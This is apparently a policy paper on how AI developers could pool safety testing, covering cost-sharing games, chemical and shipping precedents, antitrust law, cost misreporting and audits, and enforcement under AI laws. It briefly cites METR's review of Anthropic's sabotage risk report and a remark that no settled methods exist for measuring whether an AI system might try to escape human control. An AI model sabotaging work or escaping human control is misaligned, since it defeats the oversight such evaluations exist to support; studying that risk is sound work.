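American pesticide makers share tests without forming a group. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, a company can register a product by citing tests that an earlier applicant submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as long as it offers to pay for them. The first company to register a new active ingredient generally gets ten years in which nobody else can cite its tests without permission. After that, companies that cite a test owe compensation until 15 years after the first company submitted it.

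If the two companies can't agree on a price within 90 days, either can start binding arbitration. The EPA can register the newcomer's product before the arbitration ends. An owner that refuses to arbitrate loses its right to compensation, and a newcomer that refuses can lose its registration.

The law contains no formula for compensation, so the arbitrators have more freedom than ECHA. In 1983 a panel awarded Stauffer Chemical half its testing costs plus a royalty on some of its rival PPG Industries' sales. Such an award can compensate the owner of the tests for competition as well as for the cost of testing. AI developers may care more about an early release than about their testing bills, so the price of sharing could depend mostly on the royalty.

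### What carries over to AI

A regulator of AI developers could adopt many of the rules for setting prices. Itemized costs, refunds when newcomers join and a default price would help a pool that couldn't agree on a division even though a stable one existed. The American practice of granting access first and settling the price later suits AI better than ECHA's procedure, because a developer that waited five months for a decision might have replaced the model it wanted to test by then.

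Chemical test results are easier to reuse than AI test results. A chemical's properties stay the same for decades and don't depend on who makes it, so one study can serve every producer, though firms have quarreled over whether their substances were really the same. Each AI developer's models differ from its rivals' and are soon replaced, so results carry over poorly. The closest chemical equivalent to sharing results between models is read-across, in which a firm uses data on one substance to predict the properties of a similar one. REACH doesn't require firms to share data for that purpose, and ECHA has complained that this limits the use of read-across.

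Because AI tests go out of date, an equal split of the original cost would also overcharge latecomers. Suppose A and B build a $30 million test suite that stays useful for three years, and C joins for the last year. An equal split would charge C $10 million. If they instead spread the cost evenly over the three years and split each year's share among the developers using the suite that year, C would pay about $3.3 million.

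Compulsory sharing of AI safety tests would also need a different justification, because REACH is strictest where sharing spares animals, which isn't an issue in AI testing. An AI developer's tests may reveal what it is working on, whereas a chemical firm can usually hand over a toxicity study without showing a competitor how to make a better product.

In the data games that model REACH, the core is never empty. The firms were arguing over which stable division to choose, and better rules on prices could help them settle on one. Market access did keep firms in the joint registrations, because losing a registration works like an exit charge equal to all the profit from selling the substance in the EU. But since the pool was already stable in these models, REACH does not prove that a strict rule can hold an unstable one together.

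The real groups also had administrative costs, which data games leave out, so some of them may have had an empty core, though nobody seems to have checked. Most members dealt with one lead registrant instead of signing a separate agreement with every competitor, so their administrative costs probably grew more slowly than those of A, B and C. To learn whether a rule can keep firms together when the core is empty, researchers would have to estimate what smaller groups could have saved by registering separately, find a substance for which no stable division existed, and see whether its producers stayed together anyway.

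## Keeping the pool from becoming a cartel

Ocean shipping comes closer than chemicals to a test of that question. For more than a century, shipping companies could legally agree on prices, and some economists defended them by arguing that the core of their market was empty. The United States and the European Union later withdrew most of that legal protection, so researchers could see whether the market collapsed. The answer matters for AI because developers who meet to share safety tests could also agree to raise prices, delay new models or test less, and then excuse the agreement by claiming that the pool would collapse without it.

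### The empty-core defense of price-fixing

Liner ships sail on a fixed schedule whether or not they are full. Fuel and crew costs barely depend on how much cargo is on board, but a company can avoid them by not sailing. The economist Lester Telser developed the theory that such avoidable fixed costs can leave a market with no stable competitive outcome.

*Competition and Cooperation in Liner Shipping* (Sjostrom, 2009) explains the idea with taxis. Suppose a taxi holds two passengers and costs £5 a trip, and each passenger would pay up to £10. Two passengers who share a taxi gain £15 together. Three passengers need two taxis, so they gain £20. The gains of the three possible pairs add up to £45, which is more than twice £20, so the core is empty for the same reason as in the game with A, B and C. Whoever rides alone can always tempt one of the others away with a cheaper seat. A fourth passenger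 would fill the second taxi and solve the problem.

Sagers (2006), in *The Demise of Regulation in Ocean Shipping*, describes the same problem in ocean shipping. Two ships on a route make a profit, but three lose money. If three companies want to serve the route, the one left out can always offer customers a better deal. Supporters of the theory say that companies that agree on prices and sailings may give the market a stability that competition can't, which could benefit customers too.

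### Sjostrom's test

The price-fixing groups were called conferences, and each covered a particular route. The first modern one began in 1875 with five companies sailing between Britain and Calcutta. Some conferences also pooled members' revenue or limited how often each member could sail.

Sjostrom (1989), in *Collusion in Ocean Shipping*, compared two explanations for shipping conferences. If they are monopolistic cartels, they restrict output to raise prices, so output should fall as a conference's market share rises. If they instead solve an empty core, output should rise with market share, and conferences should be strongest where demand varies most. Sjostrom found that output rose with a conference's market share and that conferences were more dominant where demand varied more, both of which favor the empty-core explanation.

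The evidence is suggestive at best. Sagers objects that the test used a highly simplified model and data that Sjostrom admitted were problematic. Sjostrom called the results "certainly not definitive." In 1992 the economist Stephen Pirrong found that average costs fell over a wide range of output, as the theory requires, but Sagers notes that this estimate came from a single company's costs. Neither study compared what every possible group could gain, which the Bondareva–Shapley test requires.

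In *The Effectiveness of Collusion Under Antitrust Immunity*, a study for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Clyde and Reitzes (1995) found no significant link between a shipping conference's market share and its prices. But prices were significantly lower on routes where members could negotiate their own contracts with customers, so some conference rules probably raised prices. Clyde and Reitzes cautioned that their results could neither confirm nor refute the empty-core theory. The theory predicts wild price swings without cooperation, and they couldn't test this because conferences had existed for so long that there was no period without them to compare.

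### What happened when the cartels weakened

The conferences' American exemption from antitrust law dates from 1916. From 1961 the Federal Maritime Commission also enforced their prices. A member that secretly gave a customer a discount broke the law, and by 1992 policing the published prices took up two-thirds of the agency's enforcement work. Sagers points out that most cartels are unstable because they have no such help. The conferences' long survival is therefore weak evidence that they were solving the problem of an empty core, although many lasted for decades before 1961.

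Congress loosened the system in 1984 by letting members openly depart from the conference price. A 1998 law, effective in 1999, let members sign confidential contracts and prohibited conferences from punishing them for it. The EU's exemption ended in October 2008.

Shipping companies kept operating after prices fell. *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* (Otani, 2024) finds that container prices dropped by 51% after the largest conference member's departure in 1980 and the 1984 law, but the amount of cargo on the conference routes kept rising until at least 1990. Seven years after the 1998 law took effect, Sagers reported that most of the top 20 companies had been in business for more than 20 years and that there was no evidence of lower prices harming service. The conferences had not kept prices steady either. Customers said in a survey that changes of 30% in a year were not uncommon.

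This record is hard to reconcile with the warning that competition would ruin the industry. But it doesn't prove that the core was never empty, because the companies found other ways to cooperate. They shared ships and rented space on one another's vessels, so they could add capacity without each sending another ship. Sagers argues that this cooperation reveals a basic flaw in the empty-core defense, which assumes that rivals can cooperate only by restricting prices or output.

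They also merged and formed alliances. Bockrath (2015), in *Alliances and Concentration*, reports that four alliances controlled 75% of the world's container-shipping capacity. The paper's preliminary estimates suggest that alliances reduced trade overall, as they would if their members had used market power to raise prices. So sharing ships was less restrictive than fixing prices, but it may still have done harm.

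Otani estimates that the conferences raised prices by about 20% on one major route and 50% on another. But in simulations, a ban before 1984 would not always have left society better off, because lower profits would have attracted fewer companies and fewer new ships. Otani assumes that competition has a stable outcome, so the model can't be used to determine whether the core was empty.

Anyone who defends an agreement by claiming an empty core should therefore have to estimate what smaller groups could gain and explain why a milder form of cooperation wouldn't work, not just show high fixed costs and a history of price wars. Even then, a regulator should be wary. Sagers quotes a 1987 warning by the law professor John Wiley that people who manage an empty core "will find their powers for good tempt them to evil."

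### What an empty core would justify for AI developers

For A, B and C, the milder option is the shared facility, which is much like sharing ships. It made the core non-empty by reducing the cost of cooperation, without restricting what any developer could sell. If a facility would work, the developers can't use the empty core to justify anything stronger.

The developers' empty core also concerns only the savings from testing, so it gives them no reason to agree on prices or release dates. Customers aren't players in the testing game as they are in the taxi example, where a stable outcome has to satisfy them. The developers could therefore make their pool stable at the public's expense.

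Members could hold the pool together by cutting tests. With pairwise agreements, the pool costs $66 million and saves $24 million. Suppose the members quietly drop $3 million worth of tests, while the regulator still expects the full $30 million programme from any developer that leaves. The pool's cost falls to $63 million, its apparent savings rise to $27 million, and each developer gets the $9 million it needs to stay. The cut keeps the pool together just as the smallest sufficient subsidy would, but the public gets less safety testing. A regulator should therefore decide what the tests must cover before accepting any estimate of the savings.

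The table separates the kinds of agreement that developers might make.

| Subject of the agreement | Main danger | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Methods may reveal product plans | Share only what others need to run the test |
| Results for unreleased models | Rivals learn one another's capabilities and timing | An independent evaluator reports only a pass or fail |
| A minimum level of testing | Small developers can't afford it | Match the requirements to the model's risks |
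| A maximum level of testing | Nobody competes on safety | None |
| Release dates or a joint pause | Customers get fewer or later products | Each developer decides alone, or a government orders it |
| Prices | Customers pay more | None |

If members can see when a rival has booked the evaluator, they can guess when the rival's next model will be ready. The evaluator should therefore keep its booking calendar private.

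### What competition law allows

American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose, including agreements to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers. They judge most other cooperation under the more lenient "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Developing tests together would normally fall under this rule. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a joint research venture can also limit its liability by notifying the authorities of its work. If it then loses a private antitrust lawsuit over that work, it owes only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

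A safety motive doesn't excuse an agreement that suppresses competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe construction.

EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, except those that produce benefits consumers share, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition in the market. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. The exemption generally doesn't cover agreements that fix prices or limit output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the regulation's reasoning that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Developers with expertise in different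 dangers would fit that description, but the largest ones could easily exceed 25% together, and would then have to show that their agreement met the three conditions for an exception.

The European Commission's guidelines are also favorable to common technical standards if anyone can help write them, the process is transparent, access is on fair terms and nobody has to comply. A compulsory testing pool wouldn't meet the last condition, so a regulator who wants one should base it on legislation rather than on a private agreement among the developers.

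American companies have had less guidance since late 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines, issued in 2000, included "safety zones" for cooperation that the agencies were unlikely to challenge. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement (DLA Piper, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged them to cover AI safety and security. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed restoring the old safety zone for groups with up to 20% of a market and adding one for joint research by groups with up to 25%. A pool of all the frontier developers would probably have too large a market share for either.

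The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief has said that cooperation which helps competition is "not only permissible but also encouraged," according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). But the department still watches companies that exchange information through a third party. It recently settled a case against Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers. American Action Forum explains that the service allegedly circulated sensitive information that helped the producers raise prices and cut output. An AI evaluator would also hold secrets from every developer in the pool, so using an outside evaluator doesn't make the pool lawful if the evaluator passes on too much.

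### The dispute over an AI exemption

The most contentious proposal in 2026 was a joint slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down together and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking for an exemption.

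The request got little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. The FTC's chair questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and protection from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration dismissed a broad exemption as "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse."

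A testing pool doesn't need an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company could start building confidence in its safety without one. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A pool that also planned a joint slowdown would lose much of that room, because its members would be agreeing to limit what they sell. The regulator should therefore keep joint testing separate from any agreement to slow down.

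### Weaker common tests

Developers that compete on safety have a reason to test more than the law requires. If they all agree to do only the minimum, none of them risks losing customers to a more careful rival.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for similar collusion with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies had met to develop the technology together, which was legal, but they also agreed, without fixing prices, not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

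The pool's standard should be a minimum, and members should be free to exceed it and to advertise that they do. Any reduction in the tests should also require approval from the regulator or an independent body, because developers who write the standard themselves can present a cheaper test as a technical improvement, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether it is one.

A regulator that holds the pool together increases the risk that it becomes a cartel. The threat that members will leave is one check on the pool's conduct, and an exit charge weakens that threat. The charge should not apply to a developer that leaves because the pool's tests are too weak, provided that its own tests are at least as demanding. Otherwise, the regulator could end up punishing companies that break with a cartel, as the Federal Maritime Commission did.

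### The same blind spots

Felstead argues that joint testing can catch dangers that a single developer would miss, but only if the members share several different tests instead of replacing them with one.

Suppose three developers each have a test that misses a particular kind of fault 20% of the time, and that the tests miss faults independently of one another.

| Arrangement | Chance that a given model's fault escapes | Chance that it escapes in all three models |
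|---|---|---|
| Each developer uses its own test | 20% | 0.8% |
| Everyone uses one common test | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone uses all three tests | 0.8% | 0.8% |

With a common test, a failure is far more likely to affect the whole industry at once, although no single model is less safe in this example. Using all three tests is much safer, but real tests share some weaknesses, so the benefit would be smaller than in the table.

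Variety costs money, but the pool could limit the expense by paying for a second, independently designed test of only the worst dangers. If that added $10 million to the cost of the shared facility in our example, the full pool's savings would fall from $48 million to $38 million. Even if a departing pair could skip the second test, the three pairs' savings would total $66 million, below the new limit of $76 million, so the core would still be non-empty.

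### Barriers to new developers

A pool can harm newcomers by refusing to admit them, charging them too much or setting requirements that only a large company can meet. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), wants new safe harbors to depend on the members' market power as well as on the kind of cooperation. It argues that legal uncertainty hurts start-ups most, since they can't afford to have lawyers examine every project. The firm invests in start-ups and so has an interest in this outcome, but the distinction is sensible, because two small developers sharing a virology test pose little threat to competition.

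American shipping law offers a more direct safeguard. It required conferences to admit any qualified company on reasonable and equal terms. An AI pool could have the same rule, with fees based on how much each member uses the tests. A central evaluator would help, because under pairwise agreements a fourth developer would cost our pool more than it saved. That would give members a genuine financial reason to refuse a newcomer, which a regulator would find hard to tell from an attempt to exclude a competitor.

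The same shipping law let members leave a conference without penalty, which conflicts with an exit charge. A regulator could reduce the conflict by charging only developers whose models are dangerous enough to need the full set of tests, so a start-up with a less capable model would owe nothing for staying outside. Conferences also gave discounts to customers who promised not to use other companies' ships. The pool should not make similar deals with evaluators, because there are few of them and a newcomer may find no one else to test its model.

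### Whether legal uncertainty does more harm

These safeguards could discourage useful cooperation if developers can't tell what is legal. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter them even if they would win. A March 2026 article in Lawfare made the same argument. In 2024, Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation. Felstead suggests clearer agency guidance and new legislation modeled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing.

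It is hard to measure how much cooperation this fear has prevented, because companies don't announce the projects they drop on legal advice. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic both went ahead without an exemption. But they were limited to sharing information and testing public models, and legal caution may be one reason.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) surveyed unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Several recommended that developers ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

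Such a letter would suit a testing pool, because the developers would have to describe exactly what they planned to share. It wouldn't stop customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September, so the pool should also register under the joint-research law to limit the damages. Neither step would protect members that discussed prices or release dates. A regulator could make both steps a condition of any subsidy, and ask for a new letter whenever the pool wanted to share something else.

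## Obtaining honest figures and enforcing membership under AI law

A business review letter describes what the developers plan to share, but the regulator can't use it to check whether their cost figures are right or whether they later share what they promised. The regulator has to base any subsidy or exit charge on savings that only the developers can estimate, and a developer can formally remain in the pool while contributing very little.

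### When one pair's figure is wrong

In the earlier example with pairwise agreements, each pair of A, B and C can save $18 million, and all three together can save $24 million. Suppose A and B can actually save $21 million as a pair, because they own a laboratory with room for only two. The pairs' savings now add up to $57 million, so it takes $28.5 million to satisfy them all. The smallest subsidy rises from $3 million to $4.5 million, and the smallest uniform exit charge rises from $2 million to $3 million. If the regulator paid only $3 million, the pool would probably break up. Under an equal split, A and B would have $18 million between them, $3 million less than they could get by leaving, and no other split would satisfy every pair.

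Suppose A and B can save only $18 million but claim $21 million. If the regulator believes them, it pays $4.5 million, and the only division that satisfies the claimed figures gives A and B $10.5 million each and C $7.5 million.

| What the developers claim | A gets ($ million) | B gets ($ million) | C gets ($ million) | Subsidy ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| A and B claim $21 million | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
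| All three pairs claim $21 million | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 |

In the second row, A and B each gain $1.5 million. C loses $1.5 million, and the public pays the other $1.5 million. The pool stays together, so the regulator sees no sign of a problem. C has a reason to dispute the claim but may not know enough about its rivals' costs to disprove it. In the third row, nobody in the pool has a reason to object, because the public pays for everything.

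Developers can also gain from this kind of lie under an exit charge. If the regulator raises the charge to $3 million and recommends the division that fits the false figures, A and B get $9 million each and C gets $6 million, instead of all three getting $8 million. The lie costs the public nothing, so the regulator has less reason to investigate it.

A regulator can catch some false claims by asking for the reason behind them. Suppose A and B say they can save $21 million because an agreement between them would cost $9 million instead of $12 million. The full pool needs that agreement too, so its savings would also rise by $3 million, to $27 million. The smallest subsidy needed would then fall to $1.5 million. A and B can justify a larger subsidy only with an advantage that disappears when C joins, such as the small laboratory, which an inspector can visit.

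The same reasoning shows which costs developers would want to misstate. With a programme that costs f and agreements that cost k each, the smallest subsidy for three identical developers is

1.5k − 0.5f

as long as the core is empty and the full pool is still the cheapest arrangement. Overstating the cost of each agreement by $1 million adds $1.5 million to the subsidy. Understating the cost of the programme by $1 million adds $0.5 million. Unfortunately, the more profitable lie is about the cost that is harder to check. Developers who are planning to leave have the opposite incentive under an exit charge, because they want the regulator to think they would save little and set the charge too low.

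### Audits, safety margins and truthful reports

An audit with a fine can make lying unprofitable. Suppose the regulator audits a claim with probability p, and a developer caught lying loses its $1.5 million gain and pays a fine F. Lying doesn't pay on average if

p × F ≥ (1 − p) × 1.5

To deter lying, the fine has to be at least $4.5 million if the chance of an audit is one in four, and at least $13.5 million if it is one in ten. This works only if the auditor can recognize a lie, and nobody has records of what A and B would have saved in a pool they never formed. Heavy fines for wrong estimates would punish honest mistakes, so the regulator should fine developers for false records and treat forecasts more leniently.

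The regulator can also add a safety margin. To keep the pool together even if every pair could really save $21 million, it would have to set the exit charge at $5 million instead of $2 million, or the subsidy at $7.5 million instead of $3 million. As before, only the subsidy would cost money while the pool stayed together.

Economists have also designed ways of sharing costs that give members no reason to lie. In one devised by Hervé Moulin, the organizer offers every developer an equal share of the bill. Anyone who refuses drops out, and the organizer recalculates the price for the rest and asks again. At the shared facility, where the testing programme costs $30 million and each user pays a $4 million fee, the price is $14 million each for three developers and $19 million each for two. A developer's answer decides only whether it stays in, so it can't lower its price by pretending that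 the tests are worth less to it.

This method can leave out a developer that should be in the pool. Suppose C makes a narrower model and would pay at most $10 million for the tests. It refuses the $14 million price, although including it would cost only its $4 million fee, so $6 million of benefit is lost. We could fix this by charging each developer only the extra cost of including it. All three would then join and would still have no reason to lie, but they would pay only $12 million in total towards a bill of $42 million. In the 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no method can guarantee truthful answers, the best choice of members and a balanced budget all at once.

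A more important limitation of Moulin's method here is that it depends on the price never rising when someone joins. With pairwise agreements, two developers pay $21 million each and three pay $22 million each, so A and B would gain if they could persuade C to refuse. No other way of splitting the bill would help, because if nobody's price ever rose when others joined, every group would pay no more in the full pool than it would by itself, and the core would be non-empty. So without a subsidy, the method can work only in pools whose core is already non-empty. A $3 million subsidy would lower the price for three to $21 million each and make the method work, but the regulator would need to know the true costs to set the subsidy, and the method reveals only what the tests are worth to each developer.

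This is another reason to start with the facility. Once the regulator has a price for the facility, it can use Moulin's method to find out which developers want to join.

### What counts as staying in the pool

A developer can get most of the benefit of leaving the pool without formally leaving. In the earlier example, A gained $10 million from releasing a model a month early, and the regulator needed a $14 million charge to keep it in the pool. But if the charge applies only to formal exit, A could stay in the pool, submit last year's model for testing, and release the new one early, gaining the $10 million without paying the charge.

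The regulator therefore has to define membership by what a developer contributes.

| What a member owes | How it could hold back | What an evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier model, including internal ones | Submit an older or weaker model | Computing records and the models staff are using |
| The tests it relies on itself | Hand over its easier tests | The tests behind its own release decisions |
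| Its findings | Delay them or leave out the worst | The raw results |
| Its share of the cost | Bill the pool for unrelated work | Payroll and invoices |

Internal models are the easiest to hide. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent internal models to the data raised the estimated speed of the company's progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. A pool with data only on public models would have missed this difference.

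Tests are harder to judge, because a developer can always say that an unshared test wasn't ready. A fair rule would require each developer to share with the pool any test it uses to decide whether its own model is safe to release. Developers could still keep unfinished research to themselves.

The charge for withholding should depend on what the developer withheld. A late report might carry a small fee, while releasing a model without submitting it to the pool should carry the same charge as leaving. Otherwise, a developer considering leaving would remain a member in name and withhold its models instead.

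### What METR could and couldn't see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 are the best available evidence of what an outside evaluator can verify. They covered the risks of Anthropic's models and the speed of its research, not the cost of its tests, but an auditor of a testing pool would face many of the same obstacles.

Access was often good. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted risk report and other materials, and METR thought the report presented most of its evidence clearly. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks,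 computing, headcount and AI use. METR also saw forecasts for a future model.

This access let METR find mistakes that an outsider would have missed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR also objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. It judged that Anthropic's report had not established the conclusion, and agreed with it only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Someone checking the cost of a testing programme would need the same access to original records, since a summary can be wrong even when nobody meant to deceive.

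An accurate statement can still give the wrong impression. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Testing pools also have thresholds. In the running example, the core is empty if an agreement costs more than $10 million, so a regulator would learn more from "about $10 million" than from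 "not yet $10 million."

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public could not check it. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe in general terms what was missing. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, and he supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

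A rule that dealt only with redactions would miss evidence that a developer never put in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a report that had no specific redactions for METR to comment on but relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had left out of it. METR saw some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Governments, like the public, have been unable to get the unredacted report. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that it could not provide the full version. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

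Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. In a testing pool, those developers would be the other members, so the reason would apply even more strongly. The evaluator should report in full to the regulator and tell the other members only what they need to know. This requires a law or contract that gives the regulator the unredacted version, because a regulator with only the published report could not have confirmed METR's figures. After its earlier pilot with four companies, METR stated that no company had redacted information that mattered to the conclusions, beyond what the report noted. So pooled evaluation doesn't always lead to heavy redaction, and the amount redacted probably depends on how commercially valuable the subject is.

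Better access won't settle everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature, because companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify or disprove, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Her objection applies fully to whether a developer has handed over its best tests, but less to money and computing time, which auditors already know how to count.

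### Which laws could supply the charge, the subsidy or the facility

No existing AI law requires developers to join a testing pool, and none of the laws or proposals discussed here was designed to address an empty core. We matched them to the remedies ourselves, and no court or agency has endorsed our analysis.

A benefit works as an exit charge if only the developer that leaves loses it, and as a subsidy to the full pool if every member loses it as soon as anyone leaves.

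**The EU AI Act.** Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the $1 million charge per developer that would keep A, B and C in the pool together. But the Commission could fine a company that left the pool only if it found that the company's own testing fell short of the Act.

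The code of practice offers a milder exit charge, because developers that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the Act. If the code recognized the pool's tests as one way to meet its requirements, a developer that left would have to prove that its own tests were just as good. In the running example, this would keep developers in the pool if the extra proof cost each of them $1 million a year. It might not keep a developer that could copy the pool's published tests, since A needed a $4 million charge in that case.

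The Act also encourages honesty by letting the Commission fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. However, the Commission can request only what it needs to assess compliance with the Act, and it would be hard to argue that this includes what two developers might save by leaving a pool. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and a shared facility could grow from this. The Act's largest gap is that it doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer could keep its strongest model for internal use and argue that the Commission had no right to see it.

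**The US framework and export controls.** American arrangements are less formal. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. As of October the administration had not released the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether developers in it could share their models with foreign governments. If the framework forbids such sharing, an American developer in it could not send the same unreleased model to a European pool.

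Export controls could act as a very large exit charge. If a developer earns $100 million a week from a model, losing the model for three weeks would cost $300 million, so avoiding even a 1% chance of that would be worth $3 million. But developers can respond to a charge only if they know what triggers it. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. An official with that much discretion could punish a developer for leaving the pool, but could also punish a developer that stayed, for unrelated reasons.

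The White House also has a voluntary accord, which six AI companies signed in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and they could do so by hiring the same one. But the accord has no penalty for leaving, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to police themselves. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

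*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes the plan that comes closest to what a compulsory pool would need. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test every frontier model, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even an internal training run, after a defined administrative process. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the rules to cover every company because, even if most operate safely, a single one that does not could endanger the public.

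If one licensed organization tested every developer's models, it would be a shared facility. Its power to block a release would serve as the exit charge, and members would find it harder to hide their best work because companies would have to assess internal models as well as public ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combined powers close to a license to train. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI's capabilities but, as Parekh observes, named no government role or means of enforcement.

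Amodei also wants a waiting period before developers can use a much stronger model to improve future ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day version and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A regulator could adapt this idea by making developers outside the pool wait longer before releasing a model. In our example, a month's lead is worth $10 million to A. If a month's delay costs A the same amount, a wait of about six weeks would replace the whole $14 million charge. Unlike a fine, a wait would also give the developer time to test.

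None of these measures provides a subsidy, so a legislature would have to fund one or find a substitute. Faster government review for all members would be worth less than it sounds, because in our example an early release only moves profit from one developer to another, and nobody gains a lead if everyone is faster. Protection from lawsuits would be worth more, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability.

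| Power | Exit charge? | Subsidy? | Shared facility? | Foreign developers? | Open-weight developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, indirectly | No | Possibly, through appointed experts | If they offer models in the EU | Yes, for the riskiest models |
| US pre-release framework | Only through informal pressure | No | Possibly, through government testing | Unclear | Unclear |
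| US export controls | Yes, but drastic | No | No | Through chips and American technology | Hardly, once they publish |
| Amodei's proposals | Yes, by blocking releases or training | No | Yes, through licensed testers | Probably only in the US market | Only before they publish |

Amodei's plan is not law and may never be. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. States could act first. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Parekh would like to see existing laws in California and New York strengthened.

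### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

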